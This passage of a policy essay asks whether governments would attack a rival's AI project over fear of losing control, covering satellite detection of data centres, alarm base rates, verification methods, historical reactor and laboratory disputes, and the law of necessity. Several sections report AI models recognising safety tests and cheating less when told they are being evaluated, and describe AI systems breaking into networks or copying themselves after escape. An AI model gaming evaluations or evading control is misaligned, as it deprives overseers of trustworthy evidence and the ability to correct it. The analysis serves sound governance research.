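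AI can bring the two countries into conflict without escaping human control. Biddle recounts a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model in the spring to produce a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. A person was operating the AI throughout, so the failure was in trusting its output. China's deputy representative to the United Nations, Sun Lei, may have had such dangers in mind in September, when he urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race.

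### How much of this is the control motive

Public evidence that governments fear losing control of AI is fairly strong, especially in China, but there is less evidence that they fear a rival will lose control. The Chinese notice of 5 August is the best example between the two main competitors, followed by Wang's remarks. Australia's ministers expressed the fear more plainly than either, but about an ally. None of these officials proposed coercion, sabotage or attack to stop a foreign project, so none has publicly shown the control motive in full.

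Governments have made much larger sacrifices to limit their rivals' power. The United States gives up sales when it restricts chip exports, and those restrictions began well before any AI agent broke into Hugging Face. Advice to the public, an inquiry and a vaguely defined channel for reporting incidents require much less. They suggest that officials want to know about accidents abroad, but not that they would risk a conflict to prevent them.

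Public statements could understate how much the fear of a rival losing control of its AI motivates governments. States keep sabotage plans secret, and officials have not had to say what they would do about a disaster because the known incidents did limited damage. Statements could also overstate the fear, since Chinese officials can use misbehavior by American models to argue for Chinese ones. American views of a Chinese accident are especially hard to judge because the serious break-ins so far have involved American AI, and Washington has not yet had to respond to a Chinese system breaking into American computers.

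## Whether an outsider could recognise the danger and a strike remove it

A government that wanted to stop a rival's project for fear of an accident would have to know that an accident was likely and have reason to think that an attack would make it less likely. Intelligence agencies are well equipped to find data centres, but they can tell little from a data centre's size about whether its owners can control their AI, and destroying the building may not destroy the AI.

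### What a foreign intelligence service can see

Large data centres are hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. One image classifier they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s could be mistaken for that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

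Analysts can also track AI chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, but would still leave around a million without a known owner. They conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the largest would be hard to conceal.

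Finding a site does not reveal how safely its owners work. Two data centres could have the same chips, power supply and number of staff but handle new models differently. Engineers at one might keep each model isolated until it has passed months of tests, while engineers at the other connect it to the company network the day it finishes training. The two would look the same from orbit. To tell them apart, a foreign government would have to know how the engineers trained the model, what their tests found and how the model behaves when it has a chance to misbehave. For that it would need internal documents, a source on the staff or the model itself.

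AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes a related criticism of MAIM, which depends on states seeing each other's progress well enough to know when to intervene. States that count chips and data centres can miss advances in algorithms, as when the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress may also come faster than agencies can interpret it, and the work is spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying can cause a crisis too, because an agency that can follow a rival's progress can probably also steal its methods.

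The article is mainly about failing to notice a rival's lead, but loss of control is harder to detect in advance. A breakthrough eventually becomes visible in what a model can do, whereas a badly controlled model may look well controlled until it escapes. Some of the relevant research also leaves almost no physical trace. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis showing that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide.

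The United States and China differ in how much they can learn about each other's AI. According to AI Frontiers, American laboratories are easier to infiltrate, and American companies also publish many of their safety results. Chinese companies are more closed, but they release many models that anyone can download and examine. Published safety results and released models both tend to arrive late, since a developer can use a model internally before publishing anything.

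### What the developers themselves know

Even with perfect spying, state A would learn only what state B's engineers know, and they may not know whether their model is safe. In February 2026 Anthropic published a long report on its tests of Claude Opus 4.6, including work by outsiders. One of them, Apollo Research, saw no egregious misalignment in early versions. But the model's output included frequent remarks that it was probably being tested. Because of this, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment and said its work should not count as evidence either way.

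Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days. It found no attempts to sabotage safety research, but warned that the model might act differently if it had a real opportunity. When shown two conversations, one of which was a test, Opus 4.6 could identify the test 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Yet it mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for Opus 4.5.

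The ability to tell tests from real use is common among AI models. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge whether conversations came from tests or real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than that developer's older ones. According to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), a laboratory called Neo Research reported in June 2026 that Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, have the same ability. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) adds that Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

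Some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test, though others may not. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment from November 2026, which its author calls very tentative. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task it could cheat on, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. This fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. An inspector who used only obvious tests would have seen Fable 5.2 cheat about a fifth as often as it did without the line.

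Anthropic also looks for signs of test awareness inside its models. For the related Claude Mythos 5.2, its analysis linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company says little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

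Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' safety decisions in OpenAI's tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Its success rate moved substantially in one direction when it was told the right purpose and in the other when it was told a wrong one. A spy who stole bad test results might therefore have evidence that a model was confused rather than dangerous.

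### How many alarms would be real

Tests and spying both produce errors, so a government has to consider how often a warning would be right. Suppose 5% of rival projects are close to losing control of their AI. A warning sign, such as a leaked report that a model hid its actions from its overseers, appears in 80% of those projects but also in 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 projects, 50 are dangerous and 40 of those show the sign, as do 95 of the 950 safe ones. Only 40 of the 135 projects that show the sign, or about 30%, are therefore dangerous.

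If just 1% of projects are dangerous, only about 7.5% of those that show the same sign will be dangerous. The sign's error rates are unchanged, but there are fewer dangerous projects to find and slightly more safe ones to mistake for them.

| Out of 1,000 projects | If 5% are dangerous | If 1% are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous projects | 50 | 10 |
| Real alarms | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | 95 | 99 |
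| Share of alarms that are real | 30% | 7.5% |
| Share that are real if a second, independent sign agrees | 77% | 39% |

These figures can go into the earlier test, *sq* > *w*, which compares the risk that an attack removes with the risk of ruinous war that it adds. Suppose that half of the projects close to losing control would destroy the future, and that a strike would halve that chance. With a 5% base rate, one alarm justifies up to 7.4 percentage points of added war risk. With a 1% base rate, it justifies less than two. Less risky responses are worthwhile at much lower odds. Even if only 7.5% of alarms are real, A should phone B for an explanation and check its own networks.

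The second sign in the table helps a great deal, but only if it is independent of the first. Two spies who have read the same memo count as one source, and two tests that a model can recognise may fail together. Waiting for confirmation also takes time that A may not have in an intelligence explosion. With a 5% base rate, about 1.2% of the projects that show no sign are still dangerous, so the absence of signs does not rule out danger.

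AI Frontiers describes how this uncertainty could reinforce itself. If each side expects the other to attack on suspicion, each has a reason to attack first. B also has a reason to put out false information to avoid an attack, so A would discount even honest reassurance.

Nobody knows the base rate or how accurate the warning signs are. There are only a handful of rival projects, and no government has seen enough of them fail to learn what signs precede failure. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), no false-alarm rate has been published even for the much simpler task of recognising AI training from a site's power use. Such uncertain evidence is a weak basis for bombing a nuclear power, because two officials could read the same leaked report and reasonably disagree about whether it meant a 30% chance of danger or a 7.5% one.

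### What a strike would do to the risk

Even if A's alarm is justified and its attack destroys B's data centre, the model may survive, because it is a file and Scher describes AI systems as "trivially copyable". If B has kept a copy elsewhere, its engineers can start again on other chips, perhaps at a site whose containment they have never tested. B might also have a hidden site, which would need far less computing power to run the finished model than B used to train it.

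A strike on the chips delays B, but B decides how to respond to the delay. Suppose B planned to train its model for 12 months and then test it for six. If the strike sets B back six months, B can still meet its original date by dropping the tests, which would make the model less safe.

After a strike, B may also move the work into smaller, secret sites, where A would have less warning next time. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that governments frightened by American AI might develop their own more recklessly to keep pace. The fear they describe is of American power, but being bombed would presumably strengthen that fear. Engineers in B who had argued for caution might find it harder to speak up once the attacker was demanding it.

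These effects could outweigh the delay. Say B's project carries a 10% risk of destroying the future. After a strike, B might give up, which removes the risk. It might rebuild openly and use the delay to improve its safeguards, which lowers the risk to 8%. Or it might rebuild in secret and skip the tests, which raises it to 20%. If the chances of these responses are 50%, 30% and 20%, the risk falls to 6.4%. If they are 30%, 30% and 40%, it rises to 10.4%, even before counting any risk of war.

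In the second case the strike succeeded as a military operation, but whether it removed the danger depended on B's reaction, which A would find at least as hard to predict as B's technical progress. A strike also leaves A's own project running. If that project has the same flaws as B's, the world may be hardly any safer even if B gives up.

A would have the best chance of removing the danger by striking early, before B has a dangerous model to copy and while B still depends on a few large sites. But the evidence of danger is weakest then, because the model that might escape does not yet exist, so nobody can test it.

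### Before an escape and after one

Before an escape, the rival probably thinks its AI is under control, so it will defend the project and treat an attack as aggression. An escape would settle the argument about whether the rival was careful enough, and would put the rival in danger too.

B might then want help, and A would need B's. B's engineers would know how the system worked, which passwords it had and where it had been running. Their records could show where it went next. Bombing the data centre first might destroy those records and kill the people best able to read them.

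Acting before the system had made many copies of itself would matter more than firepower. Suppose it has copied itself to three places, and A and B together have a 90% chance of finding and disabling each copy. Their chance of disabling all three is 73%. With 20 copies, the chance of disabling them all falls to 12%, and even a 99% success rate for each copy would raise it only to 82%. Many of those copies might be on computers in other countries, and some in A's own, so missiles would be a poor way to remove them.

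A large model needs a lot of hardware to run well, so governments could slow it down by switching off the big clusters that could host it. With B's consent, A could strike a cluster that B could no longer switch off. A smaller model, though, might run adequately on ordinary computers.

### What could make control checkable

If A could check B's work directly, it would need to guess less. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check how others use large numbers of AI chips. The three technical ones are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others rely on people, through whistleblowing, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work.

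The verification methods that rely on people are the most ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but that physical inspections of data centres can often take their place. The United States has posted resident inspectors at each of its nuclear power plants since 1978, and Scher suggests a similar arrangement for AI laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which that state cannot refuse, though no member has ever used this power.

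The technical methods need years of work. Ansari reports that software can already recognise AI training on cooperative cloud services with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner trying to fool it. Meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so a programme begun in 2026 would finish between about 2031 and 2034. Such controls are practical because chipmaking is concentrated in a few companies, and it may be less concentrated by then.

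| Method | What A could learn | Readiness in 2025–26 | Why B might object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | Whether staff follow agreed procedures | Possible with existing technology | Inspectors could be spies |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether managers hid a project or ignored a warning | Ready, with uncertain results | Staff could reveal other secrets |
| Tests by outside evaluators | How a model behaves in tests | In use, but models can recognise tests | Evaluators could copy the model or its methods |
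| Devices attached to chips | Whether the computing matches what B declared | Largely unbuilt or untested | Devices could contain hidden surveillance tools |
| Meters built into chips | How much computing each chip has done | Not yet developed | A foreign supplier could gain control over the chips |

Most of these methods show whether B has followed a rule, but a project can follow every rule and still be unsafe. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to establish separately whether a technical rule achieves its purpose. A chip meter can prove that B trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing power, but not that the model will accept being switched off. Outside evaluators come closest to examining control itself, but they face the same problem as the developers when a model recognises that it is being tested. Inspecting the declared sites also does not rule out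 a hidden one. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found that they focused more on monitoring known chips than on finding unknown ones.

Checking B's procedures would still be useful. A could confirm that B keeps new models off the internet, runs the agreed tests before using them and has people review what its AI researchers do. If projects that pass such checks are dangerous only 1% of the time, rather than 5%, a later alarm about one of them has a 7.5% chance of being real instead of 30%. A would therefore have good reason to ask questions before doing anything drastic.

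### Why a rival might refuse

B's most obvious worry is theft, because inspectors who can see enough to judge a model's safety can also see much of what makes it valuable. Baker and colleagues want equipment that analyses the data confidentially and reports only whether B has complied, but B would have to trust the equipment. Inspectors would also learn exactly where B's chips are and what protects them, information A would need to attack them.

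If a rival refused inspection, A would have only weak evidence that the rival's AI project was dangerous, as long as safe projects also have good reasons to refuse. If 90% of dangerous projects and 60% of safe ones would turn inspectors away, a refusal raises the chance of danger only from 5% to about 7%. The inference is much stronger in nuclear non-proliferation, where Baker and colleagues observe that others may presume a state which obstructs inspectors has broken the rules. A refusal would be stronger evidence if A had opened its own laboratories on the same terms, because fewer safe projects would then have an excuse.

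B may also fear an honest inspection because bad news could bring sabotage, which is the same reason it might not report an accident. A would be more likely to get inspectors in if it ruled out force for as long as B cooperated.

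## What states did about dangerous foreign reactors and laboratories

Governments have often feared an accident in a country that they did not expect to attack them. Fallout from a reactor or a germ from a laboratory can cross a border whatever the owner intended, and the owner may play down the danger or keep inspectors out. A neighbour's power station does not usually make the neighbour a military threat, so these cases come closest to showing how states behave when something like the control motive is almost their only reason to act.

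### Chernobyl and the money that followed

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had noticed the fallout.

Other governments first demanded to be told about accidents. Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, they adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, on the principle that early information lets other countries limit the harm. It came into force a month later, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency now counts 136 parties, including several international organisations. The duty to notify is a small burden on members, but it helps only once an accident has happened.

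Western governments also paid to make Soviet-designed reactors safer. By May 1994 they had pledged about $785 million, according to *Nuclear Safety*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. A 2000 GAO report, also titled *Nuclear Safety*, put the total at $1.9 billion. The money paid for training, fire equipment and stronger regulators. In 1999, experts from 32 countries and international organisations agreed that the reactors had become safer.

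The donors also wanted the 25 most dangerous reactors closed, because nobody could bring them up to Western standards at a reasonable cost. All 25 were still running in April 2000. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1996) had found that Armenia had restarted one, and that owners worried about their workers and could not afford replacement power. Some experts told GAO that the aid encouraged countries to keep the reactors going. Russia's economy minister said in 1999 that the aid was helping Russia to modernise its plants, including reactors the donors wanted shut. If aid halves a reactor's yearly risk of an accident but keeps it running twice as long, the total risk over its lifetime is about the same.

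The European Union did better with countries that wanted to join it. It made the closure of eight reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania, Kozloduy in Bulgaria and Bohunice in Slovakia a condition of membership, and all eight shut between 2002 and 2009. The European Court of Auditors' *EU nuclear decommissioning assistance programmes in Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia* (2016) expected EU support to reach €3.8 billion by 2020. Dismantling the plants would cost at least €5.7 billion, or twice that including final disposal of the waste. The auditors complained that the funding gave the three countries little incentive to finish on time, and Lithuania's completion date had slipped to 2038. But the reactors had shut down, which mattered most to the neighbours. Russia, which was not applying for membership, kept Chernobyl-type reactors running.

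Ukraine closed the last working reactor at Chernobyl in December 2000, under an agreement with the G7 countries and the European Commission. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) manages the international funds for the site. Its *Making Chornobyl safe* reports that the bank has raised more than €2.5 billion for the site and added over €700 million of its own. Russia and China both helped pay for the steel shelter over the ruined reactor, so rivals can share the cost of containing a disaster once everyone can see it.

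### Four quarrels between neighbours

Sweden built its Barsebäck nuclear plant about 20 kilometres from Copenhagen. *Denmark* (Meyer 2019) describes a campaign against the plant that began with a march in 1976. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, some 320,000 people signed a petition asking the Danish prime minister to demand the plant's closure. The Danish government applied diplomatic pressure, a joint commission studied the plant in 1983–84, and the Danish parliament passed a motion in 1986. The two reactors closed in 1999 and 2005.

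Danish pressure may not have been the main reason Sweden closed the plant, because Swedes had voted in a 1980 referendum to phase out nuclear power. But Baltic Worlds (2011) notes that no other Swedish plant had closed because of that vote. The referendum may explain why Sweden was willing to close a plant, and Danish pressure may explain why it chose this one. In 2000 or soon after, Sweden's industry minister met his Danish counterpart and then confirmed that the second reactor would close. Nuclear Engineering International presented the decision as a response to Danish calls.

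Sweden paid compensation of about 5.7 billion kronor for the first reactor and 5.6 billion for the second, according to Cision's *Barsebäck*, a notice from the plant's owner. Denmark lost the electricity that the plant had sold it through an undersea cable. Power Technology reports that Sweden replaced much of the lost output with largely coal-fired power from Denmark and Germany. The closure thus removed a small risk of disaster for Danes but was certain to cause them some additional pollution. It may not be permanent, since DK Havenergi's *Swedish politicians consider possible new nuclear power plant in Barsebäck* (2025) describes local interest in building a new reactor there.

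Austria, which has no nuclear power, objected to the Czech plant at Temelín, 50 to 60 kilometres from its border. Protesters blocked border crossings for two months in 2000, and the Austrian government threatened to hold up Czech entry into the EU. The two governments reached a deal that December in Melk, Austria. RFE/RL (2000) reported that the Czechs promised an early-warning system and new safety and environmental reviews before commercial operation, and that the blockades were to end. One organiser told The Christian Science Monitor that demonstrations alone would have achieved nothing.

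Close to a million people in Austria, a country of about eight million, signed a petition in January 2002 to bar the Czechs from the EU unless they shut the Temelin nuclear plant, according to DW's *Austrians, Czechs in Nuclear Feud* (2002). Austria also tried to make the Melk deal enforceable in the European Court. Radio Prague's *Czech government satisfied with Temelin safety declaration* reports that Britain, Finland and Sweden, which all had reactors, opposed this, and Austria got only a political declaration. The Czechs joined the EU in 2004, and the plant still runs.

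The danger at Temelín may have been much smaller than Austrians believed. A nuclear expert quoted in DW's *Austria's Nuclear Fear* called the upgraded Eastern European plants "very safe". The talks at least let experts from both countries examine the same evidence. The European Commission found that the two sides had narrowed their differences on ten major issues but had not agreed on everything. In *To trust or not to trust*, an article about Barsebäck, Meyer argues that mistrust across a border can be productive if it makes people check.

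Lithuania had less to bargain with when Belarus built a plant at Astravets, about 50 kilometres from Vilnius, with a Russian loan and Russian reactors. In 2016 the builders let a reactor vessel slip during installation, and Belarus took weeks to admit it. Lithuania declared the plant a threat to its national security, refused to buy its electricity and bought iodine tablets for people living nearby. It also complained under a UN convention on environmental harm across borders. In 2019 the convention's members found that Belarus had broken some of the convention's rules in choosing the site. Belarus let European regulators review the plant, but it started the first reactor in 2020 and the second in 2023. Lithuania objected partly because of safety and partly because it feared dependence on Russian energy.

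In 2001 Ireland went to court to stop Britain from opening a plant at Sellafield, across the Irish Sea, that would make mixed-oxide (MOX) reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium. An international tribunal refused to halt the plant but ordered the two governments to exchange information and consult. Another tribunal rejected Ireland's demand for documents in 2003. In 2006 the European Court of Justice ruled that Ireland had broken EU law by taking a dispute with another member state outside the EU's courts, and Ireland dropped the case. Britain announced the plant's closure in 2011, after years of very low output and the loss of its Japanese customers following the Fukushima accident.

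### Laboratories that leaked, or might have

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat. It had joined a treaty banning biological weapons, so an honest explanation would have exposed an illegal programme. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980 and did not believe the answer, but could not inspect the site. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. American scientists who visited soon afterwards found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

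Sweden detected the Chernobyl accident within two days because radiation reached its instruments. No spores from the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak reached a foreign detector, and the truth took 13 years to come out. The Australian breach showed that an escaped AI system may be just as hard for outsiders to detect.

After the Soviet collapse, Western governments paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research and helped secure collections of dangerous germs. The United States helped Kazakhstan dismantle an anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk, and in 2002 paid to neutralise anthrax that the Soviet army had buried on an island in the Aral Sea. These efforts removed hazards and cost far less than the reactor programmes. Russia accepted money for some civilian institutes but kept its military ones closed to Western visitors, so the help had the least effect at the sites outsiders knew least about.

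The dispute over the Wuhan Institute of Virology is a harder test, because the possible harm was global and the laboratory belonged to China, a nuclear-armed rival. COVID-19 killed millions of people. Several American agencies came to think, mostly with low confidence, that it had probably begun with a laboratory accident, while others thought it more likely that the virus had spread naturally from animals. American intelligence agencies agreed in 2021 that China had not developed the virus as a weapon.

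The United States responded to suspicions that Covid-19 came from the Wuhan Institute of Virology by withdrawing money. In 2020 it cut off a grant that had supported research at the institute, and in 2023 it barred the institute from federal funding for ten years, partly because the institute had not handed over laboratory records. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for risky virus research in China and some other countries. The state of Missouri sued China and won a default judgment of about $24 billion, but only on the claim that China had hoarded protective equipment. None of this closed the laboratory, and American officials lost the little access the grants had given them. Although some American officials blamed the pandemic on Chinese carelessness, the United States did not attack China's laboratories.

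Russia came closest to using such a fear to justify a war. Since 2005, the United States had been helping Ukrainian health and veterinary laboratories handle dangerous germs safely. In March 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia told the UN Security Council that these laboratories were part of an American weapons programme and that their germs might spread uncontrollably into Europe. The UN's disarmament chief said she knew of no such programme. That November, only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation; three members voted against and ten abstained.

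There is little reason to think that fear of an accident caused Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia made the charge most prominently after the war had begun, while its troops were fighting around Europe's largest nuclear power plant, at Zaporizhzhia, which a government worried about accidents would have avoided. But the case shows how easily a government can use a safety charge as a pretext. Russia also used American help with safety as evidence for its accusation, and the same could happen if one country's engineers worked inside another's AI laboratories.

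### The bombing of the Torrey Canyon

On 18 March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran onto a reef between Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly with about 119,000 tons of crude oil aboard, as *International Maritime Conventions Volume III* records. The grounding was an accident, the ship was registered in Liberia, and the reef lay outside British territorial waters.

Prime Minister Harold Wilson explained the government's choices to Parliament (Hansard, 1967). The navy could not pump the oil out, because the ship's pumps had failed and no large enough tanker could safely get near. Gas in the tanks made any spark dangerous, and an explosion killed the head of the salvage team. The government let the salvage company keep trying until gales broke the ship apart on 26 and 27 March. On 28 March, aircraft began attacking it with bombs and aviation fuel, and continued for three days.

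Wilson called the bombing "a great gamble". It might have released up to 90,000 more tons of oil without burning any, and a trial burn of oil floating at sea had failed. He told Parliament the oil in the ship had caught fire. The BFI's *Bombing of the Torrey Canyon*, a note to a film of the attack, says the operation did not ignite the oil sufficiently and slicks drifted towards Britain and France. Both may be true, since a fire in the tanks could do little about oil that had already escaped.

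The decision easily passed the earlier test, *sq* > *w*, even though success was doubtful. Most of the remaining oil would probably have leaked anyway once the hull broke up. No government protested the bombing, which killed no one and carried almost no risk of war because the ship was an abandoned wreck on the high seas.

### Necessity and self-defence

Wilson's government offered no formal legal defence, and he said it had never felt inhibited by international law. Lawyers have since treated the bombing as an example of *necessity*, a plea that excuses a state for breaking an obligation. The International Law Commission's *State responsibility* (2001) requires that the act be the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril", and that it not seriously impair an essential interest of the states it affects or of the world as a whole. A state cannot use the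 plea if it contributed to the situation, or if the obligation it broke rules the plea out.

The Torrey Canyon fits well. Oil was already reaching the coast, salvage had failed, and the wrecked tanker was no longer an essential interest of Liberia's. A minor objection is that Britain had contributed to the danger, since the government held shares in the company that had chartered the ship (The Spectator, 1967).

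Under the UN Charter, *self-defence* is a response to an armed attack, so it depends on what the other state has done. A state can plead necessity even against a country that has done nothing wrong. Necessity therefore seems to suit the fear of a rival's accident, because a government whose AI escapes has not attacked anyone.

The older law mixed self-defence with necessity. In 1837 British forces destroyed an American ship, the Caroline, in American territory because it was supplying rebels in Canada. People often cite the case as self-defence, but *State responsibility* says it really involved necessity, at a time when the law on the use of force was quite different. It also cites the most notorious abuse of the necessity plea, Germany's use of it in 1914 to justify occupying Belgium and Luxembourg.

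Modern law guards against such abuse because necessity cannot excuse a breach of the most basic rules of international law, which include the ban on aggression. Lawyers disagree about whether necessity could ever excuse a smaller use of force on another state's territory, but it would be very hard to excuse bombing a rival's data centres this way. The draft treaty banning superintelligence relies instead on self-defence, which permits force against an armed attack, but a dangerous training run is not one. Members of such a treaty could consent to enforcement in advance, but their consent would not cover countries that stayed out.

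A state would also struggle to show that the peril was imminent. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia, fearing damage to the environment and to Budapest's water, and later pleaded necessity. The International Court of Justice rejected the plea in 1997 because the dangers were uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with them. The court added that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain to arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares might say that superintelligence is such a peril, but a government that put the risk at 10% could not call it certain.

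The rule about contributing to the danger matters too. If state A races state B to build superintelligence, and B cuts its precautions to keep up, A has helped create the emergency it wants to escape. A would have a better case if it had stopped its own project.

### How well the pattern holds

In most of these cases, states paid, sued, bargained or demanded notice. They used force against a wreck, but not against a working foreign plant. The worried state did not always bear the cost, and it often failed to get what it wanted.

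| Case | Main pressure | Who bore most of the cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight reactors in Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia | Terms of EU entry, with aid | The EU | All closed |
| Russia's riskiest reactors | Aid without such terms | Western donors | Safer, but still running in 2000 |
| Barsebäck | Diplomacy and marches | Sweden | Closed after almost 30 years |
| Temelín | Blockades and a threatened veto | Shared | More reviews and warnings, but no closure |
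| Astravets | Boycott and legal complaint | Lithuania | Opened |
| Sellafield MOX plant | Lawsuits | Ireland, in legal costs | Opened, then closed for commercial reasons |
| Wuhan institute | Loss of American funding | The institute, slightly | Still open |
| Torrey Canyon | Bombing | Britain, which sued the owners | Some of the oil burned |

Owners closed their plants when they wanted something that others could grant or were already inclined to close them. The contrast between general aid and the terms of EU entry supports the earlier point that a reward must depend on what the rival does.

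The pattern is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks. Denmark would not have bombed Sweden over any dispute, and neither Austria nor Ireland would have gone to war with its neighbour. In the more hostile pairs, the owner either had nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union and China did, or was protected by a state that had them, as Belarus was by Russia. The record therefore includes hardly any state that feared an accident, could have attacked without serious consequences, and still held back. It does suggest that fear of an accident is not enough to overcome friendship or nuclear deterrence.

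Two other cases come closer to being counterexamples. In 1995 a Canadian patrol vessel fired warning shots at a Spanish trawler, the Estai, in international waters and seized it. Canada said European boats were destroying a fish stock. Like the Torrey Canyon, the Estai was a single ship on the high seas. In 2013 Egyptian politicians, unaware that they were on live television, discussed sabotaging a dam that Ethiopia was building on the Blue Nile. Their main fear was a loss of water, not an accident. Egypt negotiated instead of sabotaging the dam, and Ethiopia opened it in 2025.

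In July 2020 Azerbaijan's defence ministry threatened to strike Armenia's nuclear plant, where a reactor had restarted in the 1990s. Azerbaijan had long called the plant unsafe, but it made the threat to deter an Armenian attack on a reservoir, exploiting the danger rather than trying to remove it.

### What carries over to AI

One reason not to bomb a dangerous reactor is that the attack could cause the release the attacker fears. Suppose a neighbour sees a 2% chance of a serious accident over the rest of a reactor's life. If bombing the reactor would cause a serious release 30% of the time, an attack is 15 times as likely to cause one as leaving the reactor alone, even before counting the risk of war. When Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to stop a weapons programme, it struck before the reactor started up and said that a later attack could have spread fallout over Baghdad.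 Bombing a data centre would not release anything comparable, so this strong reason for past restraint largely does not apply to AI.

The harm from reactors was also regional. Denmark could plan an evacuation and Lithuania could hand out iodine, and both could expect to survive a disaster. A government that expects a rival's AI to kill everyone has no such fallback. The Wuhan case offers only limited reassurance, because American officials disagreed about what had happened and were responding to harm that had already spread, not deciding whether to prevent a catastrophe they believed was likely.

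Reactor owners had good reason to fear an accident, because Chernobyl did its worst damage in Ukraine, Belarus and Russia. Engineers everywhere could study what had gone wrong, and they had safer designs to copy. Western donors could tell a plant manager which equipment to install, and the EU could compare an old reactor with an accepted standard. No such design or standard exists for controlling superintelligence.

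A reactor is also easier to replace than superintelligence. Other power stations can make electricity, so money could make up for most of what Lithuania or Sweden lost. A government that expects superintelligence to make it the leading power may see no adequate substitute. None of the reactors gave its owner that kind of advantage, yet experts told GAO that countries would run dangerous ones as long as they benefited from doing so.

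These methods were slow. Ignalina closed 23 years after Chernobyl, and Barsebäck 29 years after the first march. Methods that need decades may still suit ordinary AI systems, which will keep causing accidents that their developers can learn from. They would be of little use in a year-long intelligence explosion unless governments had agreed on the terms beforehand.

After the Torrey Canyon oil spill, governments prepared better for the next one by writing two conventions. The first, which Rares describes in *Ships that changed the law*, covers who pays for oil spills. The second allows a coastal state facing grave and imminent danger to act against a wrecked ship on the high seas. The state must do no more than the danger requires, and it must first consult the country whose flag the ship flies, unless the case is extremely urgent. A similar agreement for AI could specify whom a government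 must call before it disables foreign computers running an escaped system, and which computers their owners would switch off on request.

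## What follows when loss of control is treated as a security threat

After the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground in 1967, governments treated oil spills mainly as a problem for shipping lawyers, insurers and coastguards. They could likewise treat AI that escapes human control as an industrial hazard, or they could treat it as a threat to their survival. The choice affects which officials take charge and how drastic a response they will consider.

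*Securitization* is the process by which people come to accept an issue as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They wanted to know what happens once a community agrees that its survival is at stake, and did not try to judge which threats were real. Once a community agrees on this, its leaders can do things that ordinary politics would not allow, such as conscripting citizens, hiding information from voters or attacking another country.

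Exceptional measures become possible only after someone declares a threat, says what it endangers, and convinces an audience whose support matters. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They were warning every government of a threat to humanity. Eighteen months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress a Manhattan Project for AI to protect the United States.

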